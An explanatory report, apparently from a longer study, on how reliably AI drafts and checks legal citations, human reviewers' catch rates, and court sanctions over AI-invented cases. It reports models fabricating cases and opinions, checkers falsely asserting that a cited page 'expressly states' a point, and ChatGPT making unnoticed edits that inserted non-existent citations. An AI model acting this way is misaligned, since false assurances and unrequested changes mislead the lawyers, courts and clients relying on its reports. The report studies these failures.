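The closest substitute for a test in law comes from finance. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about an invented set of fund documents, which the models had to search through themselves. It reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Claude Fable 5 got 89.4% right when given only the relevant documents and 77.9% when given the full set, while GPT-5.6-sol went from 82.9% to 78.9%. The question set is small, and an audit of the automatic grader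 found that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the grader marks answers.

In these results, exhausting the search budget was one signal that did separate good answers from bad. GPT-5.6-sol was right 87.8% of the time when it chose when to answer, but only 44.0% of the time when it had used up its budget and had to answer. For Fable 5, the figures were 87.0% and 71.6%. A firm could log exhausted searches and send those answers to a person without asking the model how confident it is, but this would still miss the wrong answers given before the budget ran out, which were roughly one in eight.

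Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's preview version tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, but in Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, averaging 97.8% confidence and 84.3% accuracy. Fable 5 was underconfident in the same quiz, averaging 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy.

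## Tests of software that checks legal citations

Even if a drafting model's confidence is a poor reason to skip a check, a firm could use a second program to do the checking. Demir halved the number of wrong citations by requiring two models to agree. A citation checker could do better because it looks up each case in a database instead of asking another model. Published tests suggest that software can already take over the simplest checks, such as whether a case exists. It is much less reliable at judging whether the case supports the point, a check that also takes a lawyer longer.

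### Five kinds of citation error

An American case citation has several parts, and any of them can be wrong. *Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)* gives the parties' names, the volume (997), the series of law reports (F.2d), the first page of the decision (762), the page that supports the point (767), and the court and year (10th Cir. 1993). *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in real court filings into five kinds.

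| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", cited by a litigant without a lawyer in Nevada |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the point | Page 511 instead of 514 (made up for the test) |
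| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the case | A sentence on courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct, wrongly attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* |
| Misstated holding | The case does not support the point | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule about proving the exact content of a defamatory statement, which the decision does not discuss |

A non-existent citation is a hallucination, while a wrong page number, a misquotation or a misstated holding misrepresents a real authority. None of the five kinds of error covers omissions.

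### Whether models still invent citations

Citation checkers would matter less if models stopped inventing cases. To test whether they had, Liu and colleagues reconstructed 92 drafting prompts from filings that contained invented citations and gave them to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. They looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in Westlaw, a subscription database, and CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference.

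The earliest models, versions of GPT-3.5, hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 25 citations has a 27% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at GPT-4o's rate and 82% at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

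All eight models came from one company and the last is a year old, so this does not show that models in general are getting worse. In *NitiBench+*, 13 proprietary models answered questions on Thai law from memory and invented statute sections at rates at or near zero. Some small models invented up to 24%, and a version of GLM 5.3 Flash with extra legal training still invented 11%. Statute sections are probably easier to remember than case references, but the result suggests that invention may become rare in the best models. If so, a larger share of the remaining errors will be misrepresented authority, such as a real case cited for the wrong point, which neither study's count of inventions covers.

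### Recall, precision and false flags

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to test citation checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers drafted with AI, and inserted errors into half. The other 300 texts are AI-written statements of what a case held. Most of these are wrong, and the researchers verified them by hand. They ran the checkers on 390 of the texts.

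They report three measures. Recall is the share of errors that the checker flags, which is the same quantity as a human reviewer's catch rate. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A checker needs both high recall and high precision to get a high F1 score, since flagging everything gives perfect recall and poor precision.

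GPT-5 had up to 30 steps per text to look up citations, search the web and read decisions, and it kept a record of what it had verified. The search tools and this record raised its recall from 58.2% to 84.4%. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8 and similar tools.

| Measure | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
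| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Recall, non-existent citations | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, case name mismatches | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall, misquotations | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall, misstated holdings | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall, wrong pages | 52.8% | 3.6% |

For every 100 errors in the texts, GPT-5 raised about 207 flags, of which 84 were right and about 122 were false. It missed the other 16 errors. With three in five flags false, a lawyer using it still could not assume that an unflagged citation was correct. Claude Code raised only about 20 false flags per 100 errors but missed 37.

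Claude Code has the higher F1 score, but F1 weights precision and recall equally, which a law firm should not do. On these figures, GPT-5 is the better checker if a missed error costs at least about five times as much as investigating a false flag. In the earlier $10,000 example, it costs 100 times as much.

Precision would also be lower in most real work. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error. In a careful filing with far fewer errors, the software would raise fewer true flags but just as many false ones.

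### Artificial errors and paid databases

GPT-5's perfect recall on non-existent citations is partly due to how the researchers made them. They used law-report series that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a lookup could never find a match. They also did not alter any citation that was missing from CourtListener. An invented citation in a real filing can name a real series or carry a Westlaw number, and a free database often cannot show whether such a case exists. The test also contained only a few dozen non-existent citations, so by the rule of three the true miss rate could be several per cent.

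About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener. In the test, 132 correct citations had no entry there. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. CourtListener also lacks the official page numbers for many decisions, which helps explain the poor results on wrong page numbers. Commercial databases have these numbers but charge up to $100 per query. The problem is smaller in Canada because a free public database covers all its courts.

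GPT-5 missed some errors for reasons unrelated to the law. In 37% of the misses the researchers analysed, it ran out of steps before it finished checking the citation. In another 31%, it stopped early, overlooked part of the text or returned its answer in the wrong format. The excerpts had a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Unless the software lists the citations it did not finish checking, readers cannot distinguish them from verified ones.

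The checker found more than ten errors that nobody had planted. The lawyers who wrote the original briefs had made them, for example by citing volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of volume 567.

### Whether the case supports the point

Access to the right page does not solve the problem. Verma (2026), *Is this Citation on Point?*, took citations from real court opinions and briefs and altered some of them in one of three ways. The study gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation named no page, and asked whether that text supported the claim.

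| Test | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: swapped for an unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Caught: swapped for another case cited in the same opinion | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Caught: changed to another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| False alarms on correct citations | 4–44% | 5–52% |

In one example, an opinion quotes a securities case for the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page reference from 364 to 371, a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation attributed a sentence about context to that page. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses came with a similar assurance, such as that the page "expressly states" the point. A lawyer who reads only the checker's explanation has no reason to doubt it. But in 92% of the misses where the passage contained a direct quotation,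 the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a text search would have caught the error.

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's recall on wrong pages in court opinions from 48.5% to 59.8%. Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and to judge the cited page instead of the whole case. This raised recall on these errors by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 25 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, caught 78% of the errors instead of 59%, but its false alarm rate tripled from 12% to 36%.

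The prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 36.5% to 51.5%, while its false alarms rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. Verma's conclusion that the prompt made the models more sceptical but not more selective therefore understates this model's improvement, although the model still missed nearly half of the wrong pages.

Suppose ten of 1,000 citations give the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort would catch six of the ten and wrongly flag about 130 correct citations, so fewer than one in 20 of its flags would be right.

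However, tests that use wrong page numbers may exaggerate the danger. A wrong page is a milder error than a misstated holding, since the case may well support the point a few pages away. Some altered citations may also be sound, because three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. Citing a related case that does not support the point is closer to the mistake that hurts a client, and 11 of the 14 configurations caught more than 80% of these substitutions.

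Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, got better results when they gave seven models whole decisions of New York's highest court. The models had to classify each of 3,396 AI-written claims as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. The best model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. It may have had an advantage, because the researchers modelled the test on sample claims it had extracted.

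The seven models passed 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address. One unaddressed claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, but at least six models accepted the claim, apparently because their training data included what the section covers. The description was true, so the error was harmless. But a model that fills gaps from its training data may also approve a correct rule with the wrong case cited for it. Only eight unsupported claims passed all seven models, so a firm could catch more errors by combining several checkers.

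### Overruled cases and missing ones

A case can exist and support the point but still be useless because a later court overruled it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested AI models on this task with 239 pairs of cases, giving the models the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is an old model. It classified 79.1% of the pairs correctly but recognised only 21 of the 30 invalidated decisions. Earlier studies found that commercial citators also missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatment.

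Software that checks each citation in a brief cannot find a case that the brief should have cited but didn't. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) came closest to testing how well AI models find such missing cases. The researchers gave 21 models a legal question and some of the cases that a court had cited, and asked for the rest. No model scored above 7 out of 100, although the same models did far better at verifying a citation they were given. The models had no search tools, and a relevant case that the court had not cited counted as wrong, so a modern research tool would presumably do much better, though how much better is unknown.

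Missing arguments are even harder to detect. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models' briefs sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. A brief can have these flaws even when every case it cites is real and correctly described. In Hicks's view, catching them takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

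### Which checks software can take over

A firm can let software do two checks that don't depend on a model's judgment. The software can confirm that cases exist, as long as a person looks up every citation the database does not contain. It can also check quotations by searching the decision for the exact words, so a person only needs to look at the mismatches. Some of those will be harmless, such as "factchecking" for "fact checking".

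A lawyer still has to read the cited passages to see whether they support the point. If 1% of citations misstate a holding and a checker catches 83% of them, as GPT-5 did, a filing with 25 citations has about a 4% chance of containing a misstated holding that the checker missed. That is far above the 0.125% at which a $500 review of a court filing breaks even. If reading all 25 cases raised the cost to $4,000, the break-even rate would still be only 1%. The lawyer can use flags to decide where to start reading, but still has to read the unflagged cases and search separately for omissions.

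Newer products may do better, but there is little published evidence. The ABA Journal describes a commercial tool, BriefCatch RealityCheck, that combines database lookups with AI analysis to find invented citations, misquotations and inaccurate holdings. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Verma tested it. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source checker that students tried on 26 real filings with false citations. It takes about eight minutes per document, but the announcement gives no figures for recall or precision. The newest model in the LePhantomCite results, Opus 4.8, is no longer among the strongest. Better models will probably misjudge fewer holdings, but they will still need access to paid databases to check pages missing from free databases.

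## Experiments with people who review AI-assisted legal work

If software can't reliably judge whether a case supports the point it is cited for, a person has to. The value of a fixed checkpoint then depends on how many errors that person catches. Few experiments measure this. The closest ones suggest that reviewers find most errors when they have a checklist and can see the evidence beside the answer, and far fewer when they have only a confident answer.

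### Four minutes a case

If a defendant ignores a lawsuit, the court can rule for the plaintiff without a trial, which is called a default judgment. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff are usually the only people who check the plaintiff's papers. Staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, during which they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

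In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 judgments that the court had granted to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders. Of these, 4% had defects that should have barred judgment, such as a claim filed too late or no proof that the plaintiff owned the debt. The court should have reduced the amount in 10%, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before the court granted judgment.

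The catch rate can't be calculated from granted judgments alone, because they leave out any bad requests that the court refused. But the audit also included a random sample of 92 requests. The court had granted all of them, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. A reviewer who catches 39% of such defects would miss six in a row about 5% of the time, so the attorneys' true catch rate is unlikely to be above 39%, though it may be well above zero. Their review was close to ceremonial for the worst defects, and no AI was involved.

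The law students who labelled the files for the audit took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. Giving all 30,000 requests that much time would take about 5,000 more hours a year. If 4% of the requests ought to fail outright, the court would spend about four extra hours for each wrongful judgment it prevented, assuming the longer review caught them all. That seems worthwhile, since a judgment can let a creditor take part of someone's wages, but the court would have to find the staff.

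Some of the defects may be matters of opinion. Two labellers agreed between 88% and 97% of the time on the requirements that produced defects, and the researchers settled each label by a majority of three.

### The same review with an AI assistant

The researchers then built an assistant for this review and tested it. For each requirement, the software retrieves pages from the file, and GPT-4.1 picks out the relevant quotations and tables. The software looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then marks the requirement as satisfied or not and writes an explanation that cites the remaining passages, which the reviewer can open in the original document.

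After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, had the assistant. They judged 93.7% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88.4% for students without it, a relative gain of 6.0%. They also took 25.9% less time. For the seven requirements in the test, they needed about 4.3 minutes per case instead of 5.8, which is slightly more than the time the court has now.

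However, accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of review. Only 6% of the requirements had a defect, so a student who approved everything unread would have been right 94% of the time, the same as students who used the assistant. The catch rate is more informative. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Worledge and colleagues report for 204 case reviews in each group.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
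|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Every sale of the debt documented | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |

Several students reviewed some of the same cases, and the differences in the first three rows come from only one or two cases each, so it is uncertain whether the assistant raised the catch rate at all. But it clearly reduced false alarms. Students without it wrongly rejected about 11% of the requirements that were in order, compared with about 6% for students with it. This drop accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the reduction in errors.

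Students working without AI caught eight of 11 defects that should have barred judgment, while the court had caught none of six. Students with the assistant caught nine. The students used a checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and took only about two minutes longer per case than the court's attorneys. Their many false alarms suggest that they may also have been more willing to reject cases. The comparison with the court was not randomised, but it suggests that a checklist and a little more time could help reviewers catch the worst defects more than the assistant did.

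The trial also offers some evidence on automation bias. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without AI judged correctly. Based on its accuracy on each requirement, the assistant made about 104 wrong recommendations out of 1,428. The students who used it made about 90 errors. If they accepted fewer than half of the wrong recommendations, at least 38 or so of their errors came from overruling correct recommendations. Distrusting the assistant may therefore have caused about as many errors as trusting it too much.

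### People who follow wrong answers

Reviewers do much worse when they have nothing to check an answer against. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. Most participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

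In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot accepted 80% of its wrong answers. Participants without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to one solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those with access were also 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they met more wrong answers. In the default judgment trial, by contrast, the assistant had no significant effect on confidence.

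Another of the experiments paid participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Their catch rate (d in the cost calculation) rose from 20% to 42%, and the share of the chatbot's right answers they rejected (the spoiling rate, s) fell from 12% to 8%. If every rejection of a wrong answer had corrected it, the error rate above which even free review is worthwhile, s ÷ (d + s), would be 38% without pay and feedback and 16% with them. With or without pay and feedback, such reviewers would make a model's output worse if its error rate were below 16%.

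A 30-second limit made it harder for participants to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Across the three experiments, participants under time pressure corrected only 6% of the wrong answers they received. They rejected another 14% but gave a wrong answer of their own. Failing to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one matters less at a legal checkpoint, where a reviewer can reject a citation without knowing which case the lawyer should have cited.

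The puzzles make the problem look worse than it is in law, because their wrong answers were designed to be tempting and participants were not supposed to use outside help. A lawyer who looks up a case in the database is better placed than the participants were, but one who reads only a memo's description of the case and finds it plausible is in much the same position.

Pay alone seems to help less than pay with feedback. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used a model that was usually wrong on the test questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that 27% of answers were correct without AI and 9% with it, and that paying for accuracy raised the 9% only to 16%. Access to AI also cut the share of people willing to admit they didn't know, from 44% to 3%. This could be a serious problem at a checkpoint,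 because a reviewer who won't admit uncertainty won't pass a doubtful output to someone better placed to judge it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how feedback affects people's trust in an AI assistant. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the advice of an always-right assistant 67% of the time and that of an always-wrong assistant 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants could not tell a good assistant from a bad one. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

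Lawyers seldom get feedback this quickly. If a brief misstates a holding, its author may find out months later from the other side, or never. Reviewers may become somewhat more cautious after a bad experience, as John and colleagues suggest, but those whose mistakes nobody discovers will go on trusting the tool.

### Summaries, highlights and revisions

How a tool presents its answer also affects how well people check it. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students worked with complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students took 30% less time, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

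A likely reason is that highlighting takes readers to the original words, while readers who want to check a summary still have to find the passages behind it. Research outside law is consistent with this. Several studies cited by Worledge and colleagues found that people are more likely to accept wrong answers when a model gives a free-form account of its reasoning, while explanations that let them check the answer against evidence can make them less likely to. GPT-5's false assurances in Verma's tests of citation checkers show how misleading free-form accounts can be. With highlighting, however, readers may skip an important passage that the model failed to mark. There could be a few serious omissions even though the average quality score did not change.

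When people draft with AI, any errors left in the finished work are ones they failed to catch. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had upper-level law students complete legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers. The 127 students produced better work with either tool on four of six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six.

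But the work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, according to a passage from the study quoted in *Ready for Primetime*, an announcement by vLex, which makes Vincent. Students using Vincent had about as many hallucinations as those without AI. The students using o1-preview were free to check their work and still left in the 11 errors, but nobody counted how many others they removed, so the share they caught is unknown. Some of the time saved may also have come from students checking less than they should have.

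An older experiment with 59 law students (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 saved a lot of time but changed the quality of the work little or not at all. Quality gains therefore seem to depend on the tool. Both o1-preview and the 2024 version of Vincent are now old.

In another trial, four law professors at the University of Minnesota tested whether early use of AI weakens a person's own legal reasoning. If it did, it would also weaken later review. About 100 upper-level students worked on an unfamiliar topic, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it is sold. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes four tasks:

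1. Students had 75 minutes to write a memo that combined five legal sources into one rule. Half the trial's design turned on this step, because only one group could use Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or notes.
3. Both groups had an hour to apply the rule to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. Both groups had 20 minutes to revise that work with Gemini.

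Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that AI improved students' first memos by 50% to 70%. Students who used AI showed no sign of understanding the law less well on the multiple-choice test, although the professors had predicted they would. They also did better than the other students on the client problem, which everyone worked on without AI. A good AI draft may have given them a better starting point. This is some evidence that a lawyer who starts from an AI draft can still think about it independently, at least within the same afternoon.

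In the final task, students with weak memos often improved them, but some with strong memos made theirs worse. The students were in effect reviewing Gemini's suggestions, and some accepted changes they should have rejected. Minnesota Law takes this as a sign that AI replaced careful thinking.

Part of the pattern could be a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. Graders are not perfectly consistent, so memos that scored high partly by luck tend to score lower when graded again, while those with unluckily low scores tend to rise. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change this explains, but every student used AI to revise. The result is a reason to worry about last-minute AI edits to good work, though the size of the harm is uncertain.

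### Recommendations that nobody can check in time

A bail decision depends on a prediction, so the judge cannot look up the right answer. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score calculated from a defendant's age and criminal history. It rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

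*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that court employees calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Because a clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, nobody could steer particular defendants into either group. The judge always had the police account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

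*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, so the recommendation had some influence. But it did not significantly change how often the judge released people who went on to commit a new crime, or required bail from people who would not have committed one.

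The judge overrode many of the recommendations. According to the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, when shown a recommendation of cash bail, the judge released the defendant in 162 of 335 cases. When shown a recommendation of release, the judge required bail in 70 of 613. Green had reported that American judges often override recommendations to release, but in Dane County most overrides favoured the defendant.

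Following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than leaving the decision to the judge. The same was true of Llama 3, an open-source language model that the researchers gave the same facts. Human judgment was therefore useful here, but showing the judge the score added little. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and finds that AI aids have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. The results for Llama 3 and the risk score don't show how a current model would do.

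The trial is unusual because it tested a real judge on real cases. Nobody can know whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released, so the researchers could estimate how error rates differed between methods but not the judge's overall error rate. A court that requires human review of such recommendations would have the same difficulty finding out whether the review works.

### When a person and a model do better together

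In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks where people chose between options, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. People and AI together also tended to do well when the person alone was better than the AI, and badly when the AI alone was better. Most of the systems in these experiments predate current language models.

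The default judgment trial is a partial exception to the pattern in the meta-analysis, possibly because the students could check each recommendation against a quoted passage. The assistant alone judged 92.7% of the requirements correctly, students without it 88.4%, and students with it 93.7%. The difference between the assistant alone and the students who used it is not statistically significant. On whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the students who used the assistant were less accurate (91%) than the assistant alone (93%).

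With a more accurate assistant, this small benefit could become a loss. Whether the students caught 50% or 70% of the assistant's errors, their final accuracy implies that they overruled between 3% and 4.5% of its correct recommendations. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the assistant is wrong more than about 6% of the time, and this one was wrong 7% of the time. If a newer model were wrong 2% of the time and students reviewed it in the same way, the error rate after review would be about 4%. Students might overrule a better model less often, and refusing a sound request may do less harm than granting a bad one. Still, the calculation supports the earlier suggestion that reviewers should need evidence or a second opinion before they overrule a model.

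Fewer studies compare AI with practising lawyers than with students. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in early 2025, tested four legal AI tools on seven tasks, such as extracting data and summarising documents, and compared them with a group of lawyers. vLex, which sells Vincent, reports that the tool matched or beat the lawyers on four of the five tasks it attempted. Stronger models have appeared since and probably beat lawyers on more of these tasks.

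These results do not show whether a lawyer should review the output, because the lawyers in the Vals test did the tasks themselves. A test of mandatory review would give lawyers model output containing known errors and measure whether their review reduced the number of errors.

### Students, short sessions and no sanctions

Nearly all the legal experiments used students. Practitioners know more law and may spot an odd citation faster, but they also have heavier workloads. The attorneys in Los Angeles had far more practice with debt cases than the students did, yet they still missed all six of the worst defects in the random sample. In one small experiment that did use practitioners, Tan and colleagues (2025) had four intellectual property lawyers check dataset licences with AI help, but they measured the time saved and not the effect on accuracy.

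The experiments also lasted hours, while a reviewer in a law firm may check the same kind of output for years. Jones and colleagues found that trust fell only after evidence of mistakes, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves and errors become rare. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, which should have made participants suspicious, but most still accepted the wrong ones. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that long use might lead to too much trust or too little, and they plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court.

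No participant risked a fine, a lost client or a disciplinary complaint. Fear of sanctions probably makes lawyers more careful than students who face none. But the experiments with pay suggest that motivation alone has a limited effect, and sanctions come less often and later than the feedback that helped people most. The court cases in the next section show how some lawyers behave when they do risk sanctions.

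The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments measured how often a lawyer notices that an AI memo leaves out a controlling case. The closest measurement comes from the default judgment trial, in which students had to notice when the file lacked proof of one of the sales of a debt. They caught three of six such defects, with or without the assistant, even though their checklist told them exactly what to look for.

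## Court cases in which required review failed

The people in those experiments had time and instructions to review. But many of the lawyers whom courts have sanctioned over AI errors never looked up the cases they cited, although their signature, and sometimes a firm policy, required it. They therefore caught none of the invented cases, however good they might have been at spotting them. Court records are a biased sample because successful reviews seldom appear in them, but they do show where required review fails.

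### Mata v. Avianca

A federal judge in New York decided the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, in June 2023. Lawyers had used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline because, they said, their research subscription gave them too little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on such errors.

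The lawyers had another chance to check the cases when opposing counsel and the court questioned them. Searching a full legal database would have shown that the opinions were invented, but the lawyers stood by the cases and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, in large part because of what they did after the cases were questioned.

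### Six signatures on three briefs

In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a lawyer sued a Mississippi city over legal fees. In late 2025, the two sides filed three briefs containing a total of six invented citations. The June 2026 *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi describes what each of the four lawyers did.

Each brief was signed by the out-of-state lawyer who wrote it and by local counsel, a Mississippi lawyer whom the court requires out-of-state lawyers to work with. None of the signers had verified the citations, and the errors were discovered only because the court could not find the cases.

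Kathryn Williams, who wrote the city's two briefs, was a partner in a Texas firm that required lawyers to verify the output of its research software. She did not verify it, and the judge found that she used the software knowing it did not cover Mississippi law. The firm apparently left enforcement of its policy to whoever was writing the brief, which is a weak arrangement when the writer is a partner. The judge cited a similar failure in a 2025 Alabama case, Johnson v. Dunn, in which a lawyer skipped verification despite his firm's internal controls against invented citations.

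Williams pointed out that her statements of law were correct even though the cases she cited did not exist. The judge gave her no credit, quoting the Alabama court's view that doing so would encourage "lawyers who are already confident in their legal conclusion" to trust unverified AI. A lawyer who doesn't look up a case because the proposition sounds right is also applying a confidence threshold, but to their own confidence rather than the model's.

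Kathleen Wilson practised alone, had no AI policy, and drafted her brief with a program called First Drafts. She told the judge she did not know what a hallucinated case was, but the judge did not believe her.

The two local counsel were supposed to be a second check. Shauncey Ridgeway discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson but did not look at the citations and did not know that Wilson used AI. Mark McClinton had previously let Williams add his signature to filings he had not read. He did not see these two before she filed them, and he did not read them when the court's automatic notice arrived. McClinton's review was purely ceremonial, since his signature was an assurance to the court about filings he had never opened.

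The judge fined Williams $3,500, Wilson $2,500 and the two local counsel $1,000 each, removed all four from the case and referred them for discipline. Williams and Wilson cannot appear in that district for two years. The fines totaled only $8,000, but the clients lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers. A firm that counted only the fines when estimating the loss (L) would have badly underestimated it.

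### Checks that came at the wrong time

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case from late 2026 in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them and spared the third, who was local counsel. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

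McClinton also took responsibility, and he paid $1,000 and lost the case. The difference in treatment is defensible if the Delaware lawyer received the brief too late to check it, while McClinton had agreed in advance not to look. Elish's argument about crumple zones supports sparing someone who had no time to review. But sparing that person also leaves the next local counsel with less reason to refuse to sign a brief that arrives an hour before the deadline. Either way, the review was useless because it came too late to reject the document.

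A check can also fail because it comes before AI edits the brief. In Kosel Equity v. MacGregor, an appeal in the Connecticut Supreme Court, counsel did the research in Lexis, a commercial database, and then had ChatGPT reorganise the brief and help shorten it to meet the word limit. Midwest Frontier AI's *The AI "Writing Help" Trap* quotes the memorandum that counsel filed in February 2026, after the court asked about AI use. Counsel "did not notice that AI had intuitively made changes to the brief" before filing it. A later manual comparison with the sources found the errors.

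If that account is accurate, even a perfect check of the research would have missed the errors, because they entered the brief afterwards. Midwest Frontier AI considers the explanation plausible and describes a similar case from Minnesota. An expert witness had left placeholders in a draft as reminders to add citations. ChatGPT, which was editing the text, probably treated the placeholders as instructions and added citations to academic articles that did not exist. Opposing counsel discovered the false citations.

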